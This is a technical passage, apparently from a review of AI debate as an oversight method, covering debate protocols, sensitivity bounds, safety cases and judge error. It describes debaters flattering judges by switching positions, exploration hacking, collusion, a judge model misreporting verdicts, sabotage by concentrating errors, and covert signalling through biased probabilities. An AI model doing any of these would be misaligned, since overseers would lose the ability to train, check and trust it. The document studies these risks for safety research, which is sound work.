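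Raising ρ to 50 would make honesty Bob's best choice again. But it would shrink the opening payment from 1/16 to 1/2,500, which is nearly all Alice can earn against a well-prepared Bob. Allowing more fragile arguments therefore reduces the reward for a correct answer.

### How good Bob has to be

Bob's task was easy with RSA-2048 because his uncertainty was the same for every range. To show that he can also handle harder cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine improving his estimates step by step. Whenever Alice can predict, on average over many questions, how his estimates are wrong, they adjust the estimates to remove that pattern. They prove that a limited number of adjustments leaves her with almost no advantage, so Bob needs only a limited multiple of her computation.

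Nobody could carry out these adjustments, because each one requires knowing the true answers to the sub-claims. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would still have to find him.

The multiple can also be large. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, an Alice who is always right can earn at least 1/256 per debate if her arguments are stable and she can answer every sub-claim. An Alice who is right 99% of the time can be held to 99% of that plus a margin η, which depends on Bob's skill. The theorem separates the two only if η is below 0.00004. The proven limit on Bob's size grows with 1/η², here more than 600 million, and exponentially with the number of sub-claims in each split. A trained model might need far less, but the proof doesn't show this.

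Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could tell whether training had worked from Alice's average payoff, because that payoff falls below a known threshold if she lacks suitable arguments. The test is reliable only if Bob responds to her nearly as well as he can. A weak Bob would also lose to a dishonest Alice, and her high payoff would look like success.

### Letting Bob reject a sensitive argument

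Li and colleagues use the same idea in a simpler protocol from October 2026, which has no probability estimates or side payments.

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and answers each one. She loses if her answers don't produce her conclusion under the agreed rule.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit ρ, Alice loses.
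3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.
4. After *d* rounds, a person judges the remaining sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

Bob doesn't need to know which answers are false. Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that judges could trust an argument only if a random search would expose a false conclusion, and this protocol makes that condition a rule.

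The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims whose answers would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. With 66 supporting papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block, because removing 17 leaves 49, one short of a majority. Fractional block sensitivity measures how much weight one can spread over these blocks without putting more than 1 on any sub-claim. As a linear program, it is the largest possible value of

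Σ *w*(*B*) over all sensitive blocks *B*,

where every weight *w*(*B*) is at least 0 and, for each sub-claim *i*, the weights of the blocks that contain *i* add up to at most 1.

Every such problem has a twin, called its dual, with the same solution. In the dual, each sub-claim *i* gets a weight *t*(*i*) ≥ 0, every sensitive block must have a total weight of at least 1, and the aim is to make

Σ *t*(*i*) over all sub-claims *i*

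as small as possible. For the 66 papers, the best choice is a weight of 1/17 on each, which gives 66/17, or about 3.9.

Bob also uses the dual's weights to search for a false answer, picking each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would change it, so those answers form a sensitive block with weight at least 1. The total weight of all sub-claims is at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

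| Alice's argument | False answers needed if her conclusion is false | Sensitivity | Chance that one pick finds a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, and she says 99 are true | 50 | 2.0 | at least 51% |
| Majority of 99, and she says 66 are true | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| Majority of 99, and she says 55 are true | 6 | 9.2 | at least 11% |
| Majority of 99, and she says 50 are true | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
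| All 99 must be true | 1 | 99 | at least 1% |

Chen and colleagues' robustness condition, which lets a judge do without an opponent, is closely related. It corresponds to checking one answer at random, with every answer equally likely to be picked. In the second row, this check would find one of the 17 false answers only 17% of the time, because a third of the time it would pick a paper that Alice admits doesn't support her. Bob ignores those papers, which raises his chance of finding a false answer to 26%.

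### How many repetitions it takes

If Bob picks a false answer, Alice has to defend it in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. Over *d* rounds, Bob's chance of exposing a false claim is therefore at least 1/ρ^*d*, or 1/64 with ρ = 4 and three rounds.

A single run will therefore usually fail to expose the lie if Alice spreads her errors as thinly as the rules allow. But an honest Alice with suitable arguments never loses, so even one loss is evidence against her claim. If the claim is false, 293 runs will expose it with a probability of at least 99%.

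Each run requires one human judgment, so 293 runs require 293. If Alice splits every claim into 99, the full argument ends in 99³ = 970,299 small questions, more than 3,000 times the number of judgments. She doesn't have to write out the full argument, only 297 sub-claims per run, or about 87,000 in 293 runs even if she starts afresh each time. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment for the same argument, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 questions.

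The calculation assumes that the person's judgments are always right. If 1% of them were wrong at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 293 runs about 95% of the time. The protocol could allow a few losses, but a dishonest Alice might lose only about 2.5% of her runs and an honest one 1%, so telling them apart would take many more runs.

### How the two guarantees differ

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, responds as well as it can. The leader chooses the strategy that maximizes its own reward given that response. Alice leads because the proof builds Bob's estimates around the mistakes that a particular Alice could exploit. If she changes her strategy, he may need new estimates, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in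 training for each update to Alice.

Li and colleagues describe honesty in their protocol as a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice with a suitable argument for a true claim wins against every Bob. Against a false claim, Bob can follow the same instructions whatever Alice does. In a single run, however, a Bob who knew where the flaw was would do better to go straight to it, so the instructions are not dominant there. The description fits the repeated debate, where following the instructions already wins almost every time.

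Prover-estimator debate also has only an average-case guarantee, which applies to a whole distribution of questions. Bob's estimates may be far off on a particular question, as long as Alice can't predict how. Similarly, a forecast of a 30% chance of rain can be good even though it will either rain or stay dry, and people with no better information can't profit by betting against it. The newer protocol has a worst-case guarantee, which applies to each claim separately, so its verdict can also settle a single question.

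### Why a better protocol would need a different kind of judge

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees Alice's entire argument and may question her freely. The checker may also ask for *m* human judgments, and Bob's predictions of what people would say count towards this number. Human judgment is a black box, so the checker can learn an answer only by asking.

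Suppose Alice's argument is sound and the checker is more likely to ask about some judgments than others. If the sensitivity is at least ρ in every round, there is always a sensitive block that the checker rarely asks about. In a second world, people would give the opposite answer to every question in that block, so Alice's conclusion would be false. The checker can't tell the two worlds apart unless it asks about something in the block, which happens with probability at most *m*/ρ^*d*.

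To be right at least 99% of the time in both worlds, the checker therefore needs at least 0.98ρ^*d* judgments. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the minimum is 63, compared with 293 for the protocol. If all 99 sub-claims must be true in every round, the minimum is about 951,000 of the 970,299 questions, so no clever rule can avoid checking nearly everything. (The proof assumes that all these questions are different. If many were the same, one judgment would settle them all.)

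Going further would require knowing something about how human judgments relate to each other. Chen and colleagues show that if the black box is a low-degree polynomial, the judge needs to ask it only one question, even with a single AI system and a fragile computation, provided that the system has limited computing power. This is possible because the polynomial's answers constrain one another, much as two points determine a straight line. A database can be rewritten as such a polynomial, but a person's opinions on two contract clauses aren't related so exactly. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind human judgment, though they hope that some weaker assumption might work.

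In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary of the first protocol, Beth Barnes proposes looking for rules that depend on what the debaters know. The rules would distinguish long arguments where the debaters understand the subject well enough to find any flaw quickly from those where they would have no idea where to look. Such rules could accept a long, fragile argument of the first kind. Neither protocol can do this, because both assess sensitivity without taking into account whether Bob could find the flaw.

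### Which claims have stable arguments

The best candidates are claims with many separate lines of support. Scientists who combine several studies often test stability informally by leaving out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice support her code with many tests. Bob might doubt that any one test proves much but still accept that together they make the code likely to work.

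Proofs are at the other extreme, since one false step can ruin them. Alice can't make a proof stable by declaring that most of its steps are enough, because the agreed rule has to give the right conclusion whenever the answers to the sub-claims are right. Barnes objected that prover-estimator debate excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. That was true of the version at the time, which required errors to shrink in each round. The current version allows them to grow by a factor of ρ, so when ρ is 4, an argument with three essential steps is acceptable but a proof with 1,000 is not.

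Whether a claim has a stable argument can also depend on which side is true. In the earlier example of a machine that is safe only if all five parts work, the argument for safety has a sensitivity of 5. The argument that the machine is unsafe has a sensitivity of 1, because Alice can name one broken part and the judge can check it. Arguments that a system has no flaws usually resemble the argument for safety, but with far more than five parts.

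Some questions fit neither pattern. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case for debate, gives the example of asking whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. An answer would rest on a sense of which proofs are natural, and Pfau finds it unclear what would count as independent evidence for that. Brown-Cohen and Irving say their work doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Barnes thinks the protocol doesn't solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments, but that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have found more stable arguments by using more independent lines of evidence.

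Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose stabilizing a fragile argument by replacing each human judgment in it with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. If each piece points to the right answer two-thirds of the time, a majority of 25 pieces is right about 96% of the time. But if the pieces are 25 papers that all used the same faulty dataset, the majority is no more reliable than one paper. The protocol doesn't check for independence, so someone has to establish it another way. If they wrongly treat the evidence as independent, the debate can reliably reach a false conclusion.

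Small models struggle even to find sensible sub-claims. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play Alice and Bob on reading-comprehension questions. Alice's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. In a sample debate, Bob's probabilities stayed near 50% even though he could see the passage, and Alice's average reward stayed near or below zero. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their experiment can't establish that, because they tested no strong model. It also provides little evidence about stability, because the sub-claims didn't form coherent arguments.

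### What happens to true claims without them

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety, because Bob can still defeat a false claim without it. But without stability, Alice can lose even when her claim is true. For example, if exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her and the limit is 4, she loses Li and colleagues' debate as soon as she reports the papers accurately.

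If Alice survives enough runs, her claim is almost certainly true, but if she loses, it may be false, or true but supported only by a fragile argument. One remedy would be to hold two series of debates, with Alice defending "yes" in one and "no" in the other. If neither defence survived, the judge could abstain.

Training is harder to repair, because a fragile question gives Alice a reason to exaggerate. Suppose again that 50 papers support the claim, and that the debate has one round. If Alice says that 66 support it, her argument passes the sensitivity test, and Bob has only a 24% chance of picking one of her 16 false answers. She therefore wins 76% of the time by exaggerating and never by being accurate. She could also give the wrong answer and say that 66 papers fail to support the claim, when only 49 do. This requires one more false answer and wins 74% of the time. Repeating the debate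 reduces both figures to almost nothing, but still doesn't reward the accurate report.

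## What the debaters must know, want and learn

Both protocols' guarantees hold only if the debaters play well and try to win. A false claim with a findable flaw can still go unrefuted if Bob doesn't know enough to find the flaw, prefers not to mention it, or never learned to look for it.

In a 2025 sketch, Buhl and colleagues combine these assumptions into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

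The argument has four steps:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near equilibrium, at most a small share of the agent's answers are wrong.
3. That share stays small while the company uses the agent.
4. In this setting, so few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

### Comparing the debate with a trusted process

Debate exists because people can't check the agent's answers themselves, so to establish step 2, Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary process, M. It writes out every argument and counterargument at every stage and has simulated human judges assess every path through the resulting tree. M would take far too much computation to run, but they hypothesise that its answers would be mostly true. A debate should reach the same answers by following a single path.

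This requires the debate to match M apart from small errors, and M's answers to remain mostly true despite those errors. The debate may not match M when arguments are obfuscated, because M would examine the flawed step while debaters with limited computing power might never find it. Whether M's answers are true depends on whether judges are competent, arguments are stable, and splitting a claim into parts is a good way to assess it.

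Splitting a claim into sub-claims can hide a change in what a word means. Suppose one sub-claim calls a drug "effective" because it lowers blood pressure, and another takes "effective" to mean that it prevents strokes. Each sub-claim may be true in its own sense of the word while the conclusion is false. If judges see only the last sub-claim on each path, M might accept the conclusion, and a debate that matched M perfectly would then be wrong too. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

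### Knowing the truth or being able to find it

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so a debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer doesn't count as honest. Rewarding sincerity wouldn't help such a debater, and an opponent might not either, since two copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. If both wrongly think an old experiment was sound, neither will question it, and the judge will see a claim that nobody disputes.

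Theoretical work on debate usually treats an AI system's advantage over people as extra computing power. Lechner and colleagues think the advantage is more likely to be knowledge. They suggest that when a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, seems to solve an intractable problem, it has learned something about the cases that occur in nature. Such knowledge can be hard to use in a debate, because a debater may recognise the right answer without being able to give reasons for it. Buhl and colleagues have the same worry about research taste, the sense of which projects are promising.

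A critic also has to know more than the judge. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Believing one's own side

The central claim of debate is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Carro and colleagues point out that a liar must believe its claim is false. A debater who is convinced of a wrong answer is therefore not lying, and might defend it as well as the opponent defends the right one. Most experiments assign one debater the wrong answer without checking what it believes.

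To find out what four models believed, the researchers asked each one 300 questions five times, then asked reworded versions. They dropped every question on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145. For each remaining question, they described to each model a judge who would probably disagree with it. For instance, a model that put duty above revenge faced a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The model then chose which side to defend before that judge.

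The models often abandoned their earlier view for the one that suited the judge, but rarely did so when they had no description of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, while the two GPT models switched more often in debate.

Only the debaters saw the description. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective, so the experiment shows what the debaters thought would please a judge, not what actually pleased one. It still exposes a risk in letting debaters choose their answers. If both know which way the judge leans, both may choose that side, and then the judge won't hear the case for the other.

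Debaters' advantage when defending what they believed also appeared in consultancy, and Carro and colleagues take this as support for the central claim. However, GPT-5-chat gave higher ratings to arguments written against the models' own beliefs, including for their use of evidence. They suggest this is because lying takes more effort and produces more elaborate stories, as it does in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI systems.

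This support is weak. Haiku may have shared the debaters' opinions, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that giving the same answer to a reworded question is a fairly weak test of belief. Even if conviction does make a debater more persuasive, this helps the judge only when its convictions are true.

### Being about equally skilled

In the same experiments, GPT-o3 won 80% of its simultaneous debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with each model defending each side equally often. If exactly one side of each question had been right, the judge could have picked it in at most 70% of these debates. GPT-o3 would have defended the right side in half of them. Even if it had won all of those, it would have had to win 60% of the other half to reach 80% overall. The judge would then have been right in every debate where GPT-o3 was right and in 40% of those where it was wrong, or 70% overall.

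Self-play avoids much of this problem, because one model plays both sides. But one role can still be harder than the other. In preliminary experiments for their 2026 paper, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic soon won almost every debate unless they limited the length of its critiques.

Prover-estimator debate gives the two sides different tasks, so Buhl and colleagues require that Bob need at most a polynomial factor more computing power than Alice. This requirement rules out an exponential factor, but a polynomial one can still be large. If the factor were *n*³ for a question of length *n*, Bob would need a million times Alice's computing power for a question of length 100.

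### Wanting to win

A zero-sum reward gives the debaters no reason to help each other. They can't both gain by taking turns winning, because their total reward over many debates is fixed. They would collude only if they cared about something other than the reward, such as getting a particular answer accepted. Two copies of one model could easily share such a goal.

Buhl and colleagues warn that the judge, an AI model trained to predict human verdicts, might also deliberately misreport them, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Developers could try to show that the model can't do this, but that may not work for very capable judges.

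Training works against collusion, because each time Bob exposes a flaw, the reward makes him more likely to do it again. Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that training raised accuracy even when a prompt pushed the model towards misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging, but a model that follows a bad prompt may be easier to correct than one trying to protect its own goal.

### Trying the good counterarguments

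A model could avoid such correction through exploration hacking, which means deliberately not trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training can't reinforce it. Suppose Bob knows a decisive objection to Alice's flawed argument but raises it in only one debate in a million. Over 100,000 training debates, the chance that he ever raises it is about 10%. If he never does, Alice's argument keeps winning, and her reward levels off just as it would if the argument were sound.

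This makes step 1 of the safety case hard to establish. The equilibrium is between policies, the rules that determine what each model does in every debate, not between strategies for a single debate. Developers can see when rewards stop improving, but this shows only that the debaters have reached a local equilibrium, where small changes don't help but a completely different way of arguing might.

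Buhl and colleagues would first prove that suitable debaters exist, then argue that training can find them. When one player commits first and the other responds, an algorithm can efficiently find the equilibrium in games small enough to write out as a table of strategies and payoffs. Debate is much too large for such a table. If the debaters had a dominant strategy, as in Li and colleagues' protocol, they wouldn't need to predict each other, but training would still have to find that strategy.

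Buhl and colleagues' argument lacks an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. One idea is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, Buhl and colleagues would count this as evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking. But her reward would also stay steady if Bob was the one refusing to explore. Another idea is to sample many arguments from a trusted model and keep the best ones, which sets a minimum for what the debaters ought to have found. Other proposals involve examining the debaters' internal workings. Nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee, and Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap in their argument.

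### Learning how the judge decides

Most analyses of debate assume that the debaters already know which arguments the judge will accept. In training, they have to learn this from verdicts. Lechner and colleagues model this learning as a series of *T* debates. In each one, a Proposer answers a question and argues for its answer, a Responder argues against it, and both see the verdict. They aren't told the right answer and know only a set of possible judges, each of which validates the truth as defined earlier. This means the Proposer can secure a verdict for the right answer whatever the Responder says, but can't do this for a wrong one.

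When the debaters don't know the judge, aiming to minimise worst-case losses gives the Responder no guidance. In the worst case, the Proposer always makes an irrefutable argument and the Responder loses all *T* debates whatever it does, so even a Responder that never objects counts as optimal. If both debaters had this aim and knew the judge, the Proposer would give the right answer every time.

The earlier example with one question, a strong argument and a weak argument shows the damage this can do. The Proposer doesn't know which of the two answers is right or which argument is strong, so it has four combinations to try. It picks one at random and switches only after a loss. Suppose the Responder always gives the reply that favours the Proposer. A quarter of the time, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, wins, and repeats the mistake for ever. The expected number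 of mistakes is therefore at least *T*/4, or 250 in 1,000 debates, even though the Proposer loses at most 1.5 debates on average.

Lechner and colleagues propose minimising regret instead, which measures how many losses a debater could have avoided. The Responder's regret is its losses, *L*_R, minus the number of debates, *U*, in which the Proposer made an irrefutable argument. The Proposer could have won every debate if it had known the judge, so its regret equals its losses, *L*_P. The number of mistakes, *M*(*T*), is at most the sum of the two regrets:

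*M*(*T*) ≤ *T* − *U* = *L*_P + (*L*_R − *U*).

The inequality holds because an irrefutable argument always supports the right answer, so mistakes can occur only in the other *T* − *U* debates. The equality holds because exactly one debater loses each debate. In the example, a Responder that always objects has no regret. The Proposer then loses 1.5 times on average before it finds the right combination, so it makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

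Regret is harder to measure than losses because it depends on how the judge would have reacted to replies that nobody made. Developers could estimate it by trying several replies to the same argument and comparing the judge's reactions. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training method makes this possible, because it already samples several responses at one turn while keeping the earlier turns fixed.

### Whether opponents learn more slowly than partners

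Minimising worst-case regret can fail too. In another example from Lechner and colleagues, the judge gives the right verdict on one special question whatever the debaters say. There are infinitely many other questions, all with the answer 0, but on each one the Proposer has to guess which argument is strong. If every debate is about a new question, the Proposer may lose half of them, so no strategy can guarantee an expected regret below *T*/2.

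This sets such a low standard that a Proposer can meet it while ignoring every verdict on the special question. If that question comes up in every debate and the Proposer keeps guessing, it will be wrong half the time on average and never improve. Two cooperating debaters would learn the answer from the first verdict and make at most one mistake.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that training debaters to cooperate may be a promising alternative. But the example is a stronger argument against the worst-case standard than against having opponents. An opposed Proposer that remembered the first verdict would have the same worst-case regret of *T*/2 but make at most one mistake on the special question. The theorem shows that opposed debaters can meet the standard without learning, but it doesn't show that they are unable to learn.

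Cooperation also depends on both debaters wanting correct answers, which debate is supposed to bring about. Developers can't simply reward cooperating debaters for making few mistakes, because they don't know which answers are mistakes.

Learning can be slow even when the debaters cooperate fully. Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension as the smallest number of mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee if they don't choose at random. One of their examples, with a single question and 40 possible arguments, has a dimension of 10. Either the answer is 0 and the judge always says so, or the answer is 1 and the judge recognises this only when one particular argument appears. The debaters can test two arguments at a time, so they need 20 debates to test them all. By alternating between the two answers, they make 10 mistakes. If someone told them the right answer after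 the first debate, they would make at most one.

### Keeping errors rare and harmless

Even well-trained debaters may behave differently once the company deploys the agent. To support step 3 of the safety case, Buhl and colleagues would continue training throughout deployment. Debates would cover every answer and action, and developers would update the models regularly. Another version of the model would check each finished paper in several debates, and the company would use only papers that passed all of them.

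Step 4 depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of its actions are wrong on average, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If errors happened independently, fewer than one run in a million would contain 30 or more of them. But an average of 1% is also consistent with 30 errors in a third of the runs and none in the others. An agent intent on sabotage would concentrate its errors like this, so a low average alone doesn't rule out sabotage.

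Buhl and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that every error does as much harm as possible. Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent errors in different runs from adding up. But copies of one model might coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can predict what the others will do. The argument also doesn't cover high-stakes settings, where a few errors could be disastrous. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

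Another weakness they mention is that a paper might contain no false claims and still mislead readers through what it emphasises. Such a paper would correctly pass a debate about whether it contains untrue claims.

### Correct verdicts that serve another aim

In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland and colleagues study debaters who exploit this freedom. Suppose a bridge is unsafe and Alice has to show it. She has several true pieces of evidence, any of which would be enough, and she chooses those that suggest someone neglected the bridge's maintenance. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms a view about who is to blame.

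They describe such a debater with two functions of the question *x* and the complete record of the debate, *h*. The task objective, Φ(*x*, *h*), measures how well the debater does what the protocol rewards, for instance 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The latent objective, Ψ(*x*, *h*), measures some other effect that the debater cares about. Its overall aim is to maximise the average of

Φ(*x*, *h*) + λΨ(*x*, *h*),

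where λ ≥ 0 is the weight it gives to the latent objective. The debater considers only strategies whose average task score is at least some acceptable level γ. If several strategies meet that level, it can choose among them according to Ψ.

Alice can convey extra information without distorting any evidence. In one example, she has to find a marked item in a list, and any marked item is a correct answer. A hidden fact determines whether a quarter or three-quarters of the marked items are in the second half. If she searches at random, the half in which she finds an item is a clue to that fact. She can strengthen the clue by searching one half more often.

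### How much a debater can reveal and still win

Holland and colleagues calculate the trade-off for doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice states a probability at each step. A hidden fact *Q* is +1 if true and −1 if false, and Alice adds Δ*Q* to each probability, which shifts them all slightly up or down. The latent objective is the number of bits that what the judge sees of the debate reveals about *Q*.

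Bob makes his own estimate and challenges Alice if hers differs by at least 1/(2*d*), where *d* is 150*K* rounded up, as before. If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), an honest Bob almost never has grounds for a successful challenge. Alice's chance of winning then stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the task itself produces "yes". Meanwhile, over *T* steps, she reveals an amount at least proportional to

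*H* · min(1, Δ²*T*),

where *H* is the judge's initial uncertainty about *Q* in bits. The result assumes that the true probability at each step is between 1% and 99%, since a nearly certain step leaves little room for bias.

This channel is slow. When *K* is 1, *d* is 150, so Δ must stay below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that limit, Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. Alice could reveal the fact sooner with a larger bias, but Bob would be more likely to catch her. The calculation doesn't cover debaters that write ordinary prose, which have many more ways to choose their words and evidence.

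### Checking for a consistent bias

The proposed remedy lets Bob challenge a pattern as well as a single step. He can claim that Alice's probabilities have been too high or too low on average over the last *W* steps. The judge then estimates the right probability for each of those steps and rules against Alice if the average difference is at least 1/(4*d*√*W*). Random errors tend to cancel out over many steps, so a longer window can expose a smaller consistent bias.

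Holland and colleagues prove that, with this check, an honest Alice defending a correct "yes" still wins at least 60% of the time. An Alice with a consistent bias of at least 1/(*d*√*W*) wins less than 1% of the time.

The window must be longer than 256 steps before this guarantee covers any bias small enough to have been safe under the old rules. With *K* = 1 and *W* = 256, the judge would need about 11 billion samples to settle one such challenge. If the steps called for human judgment, each sample would require asking a person a question.

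The check also catches only a bias in one direction. Alice could raise her probabilities on odd steps and lower them on even steps when *Q* is +1, and do the reverse when it is −1. Her average bias would be close to zero, but anyone who knew the code could still read *Q* from the pattern. Holland and colleagues therefore present the check as a defence against the strategy they studied, not as a guarantee that the transcript reveals nothing else.

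### What remains of a faithful verdict

The comparison stays faithful as long as the target criterion covers only whether the answer is correct. If it also covered how fairly the debaters presented the evidence, the judge might prefer the side with the lower target score, and the comparison would no longer be faithful.

The verdict doesn't justify trusting anything else the judge learned during the debate. If the same person later decides who should pay for repairs, they will already have heard one side of that dispute from Alice. Bob had no reason to answer it, because his reward depended only on whether the bridge was unsafe. Training on the verdict would not discourage Alice from slanting her arguments, because her slanted and balanced arguments win equally often and so earn the same reward.

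A separate debate about the cause of the damage would give Bob a reason to reply, but someone would first have to notice that Alice had raised the issue.

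## How the judge's errors affect the result

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the human judge answers the last question in a debate correctly. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes scalable oversight as turning hard problems into easier ones that humans can judge reliably. For debate to achieve this, people must be able to answer the easier questions, their instructions must match the target criterion, and debaters must not be able to steer the debate towards questions that people get wrong.

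### Whether people can answer the small questions

Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof that runs to thousands of pages. Alice says that the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1729, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute to a single inference in category theory, a field the judge has never studied. The judge might still be able to check the inference, much as anyone can check that if all wugs are blue and this is a wug, then it is blue. But Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy. They didn't know whether people are good at checking sentences full of unfamiliar words, or whether a debater could use a flawed one without the judge or the opponent noticing.

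Many small questions aren't logical inferences. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate about whether a new AI agent is secretly pursuing its own goals. One sub-question might be how relevant an experiment on a different model is to this agent. Experts may disagree about that, and misjudging it could invalidate the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting up a question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, though they don't know how often this holds in safety research. Even when it holds, it isn't enough for the theorems, because a part can be easier to judge than the whole and still be too hard for the judge.

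A judge can also be wrong about a point that neither debater thinks to discuss. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe an informal debate on theoretical computer science in which a layperson sided with the lying expert after misunderstanding the question. The honest expert didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the misunderstanding. In a second debate, on a different question, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest expert. Two debates are weak evidence, but letting the judge ask questions is an easy precaution.

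### What the judge is told to reward

Suppose the judge is told to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing, as Irving and colleagues suggested, and the question is when the last train leaves. Alice says late in the evening, which is true. Bob says 22:40, but the train leaves at 22:45. Bob's answer is false but much more useful, and the instruction doesn't specify how much truth to trade for how much usefulness. To make that trade correctly, the judge must already know how to apply the target criterion. The judge must also know that Bob is off by five minutes, which is what the debate was supposed to reveal.

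Telling the judge to pick the answer that is more likely to be correct may not reward the arguments that make debate work, even though it seems simpler. In the prime-counting game, Alice must split her total into two counts so that Bob can challenge one. Without that rule, she would have little reason to split it, because each extra count gives Bob something to attack. If the debater who answers first is usually right, she can also win on reputation, without any evidence. Making a debater lose for the first statement the judge recognises as false doesn't help either, since the safest strategy is then to say nothing the judge can check.

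The judge could instead assume that a debater could have defended any claim the opponent left unchallenged. Alice then benefits from splitting her total, because the judge will accept her counts if Bob does. But early in training Bob wouldn't know how to challenge a false count, so judges would have to make this assumption for some time before it became sound.

Judges may also find it unnatural that refuting one of the opponent's arguments is supposed to be enough to win. If Bob makes an emotionally powerful point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, Irving and colleagues expect that the judge may be tempted to keep believing the powerful one. To protect cases built from many pieces of weak evidence, they suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its author has overstated it.

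### Random and systematic errors

If one judge is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take a vote. Suppose an odd number *n* of judges each have a probability *p* of being right, independently of each other. The probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*i*), for *i* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* judges from *n*. Condorcet's jury theorem describes what happens as *n* grows. The majority becomes almost certain to be right if *p* is above ½ and almost certain to be wrong if *p* is below ½.

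| | One judge | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judge is right 60% of the time on every question | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| Each judge is right 40% of the time on every question | 40% | 25% | 2% |
| Each judge is right 70% of the time on three-quarters of questions and 30% on the rest | 60% | 71% | 75% |

The judges in the last row are right 60% of the time on average, like those in the first, but the same quarter of the questions misleads most of them. With enough judges, a majority vote removes their random errors on the other questions but is almost always wrong on that quarter, so adding judges can't raise its accuracy above 75%. Someone who knew only that each judge was right 60% of the time would expect the majority of 101 judges to be wrong on one question in 50, when it would actually be wrong on one in four.

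AI judges may share errors even more than people do. Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared weights, training data and training processes can make AI agents' outputs more correlated than human work. A hundred copies of one model are therefore not equivalent to a hundred independent jurors.

Training has much the same effect as a very large vote, because debaters learn to rely on whatever wins slightly more often. Irving and Askell therefore describe debate as an amplifier. It would improve on a judge above some threshold of ability and magnify the biases of a judge below it. They call this threshold an intuition, and it may differ between questions. They hope that selection and training could produce "superjudges", like the "superforecasters" whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock found among amateurs predicting world events. In Tetlock's research, a brief course in probability still improved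 people's forecasts a year or two later. But good judges are harder to identify than good forecasters, because forecasts eventually prove right or wrong, while debate is for questions whose answers nobody can look up.

### How debaters find the judge's blind spots

The last row of the table assumes that misleading questions come up a quarter of the time. A debater who benefits from them will try to make them come up every time. If the debater succeeds, a majority of 11 judges would be right in only 8% of debates.

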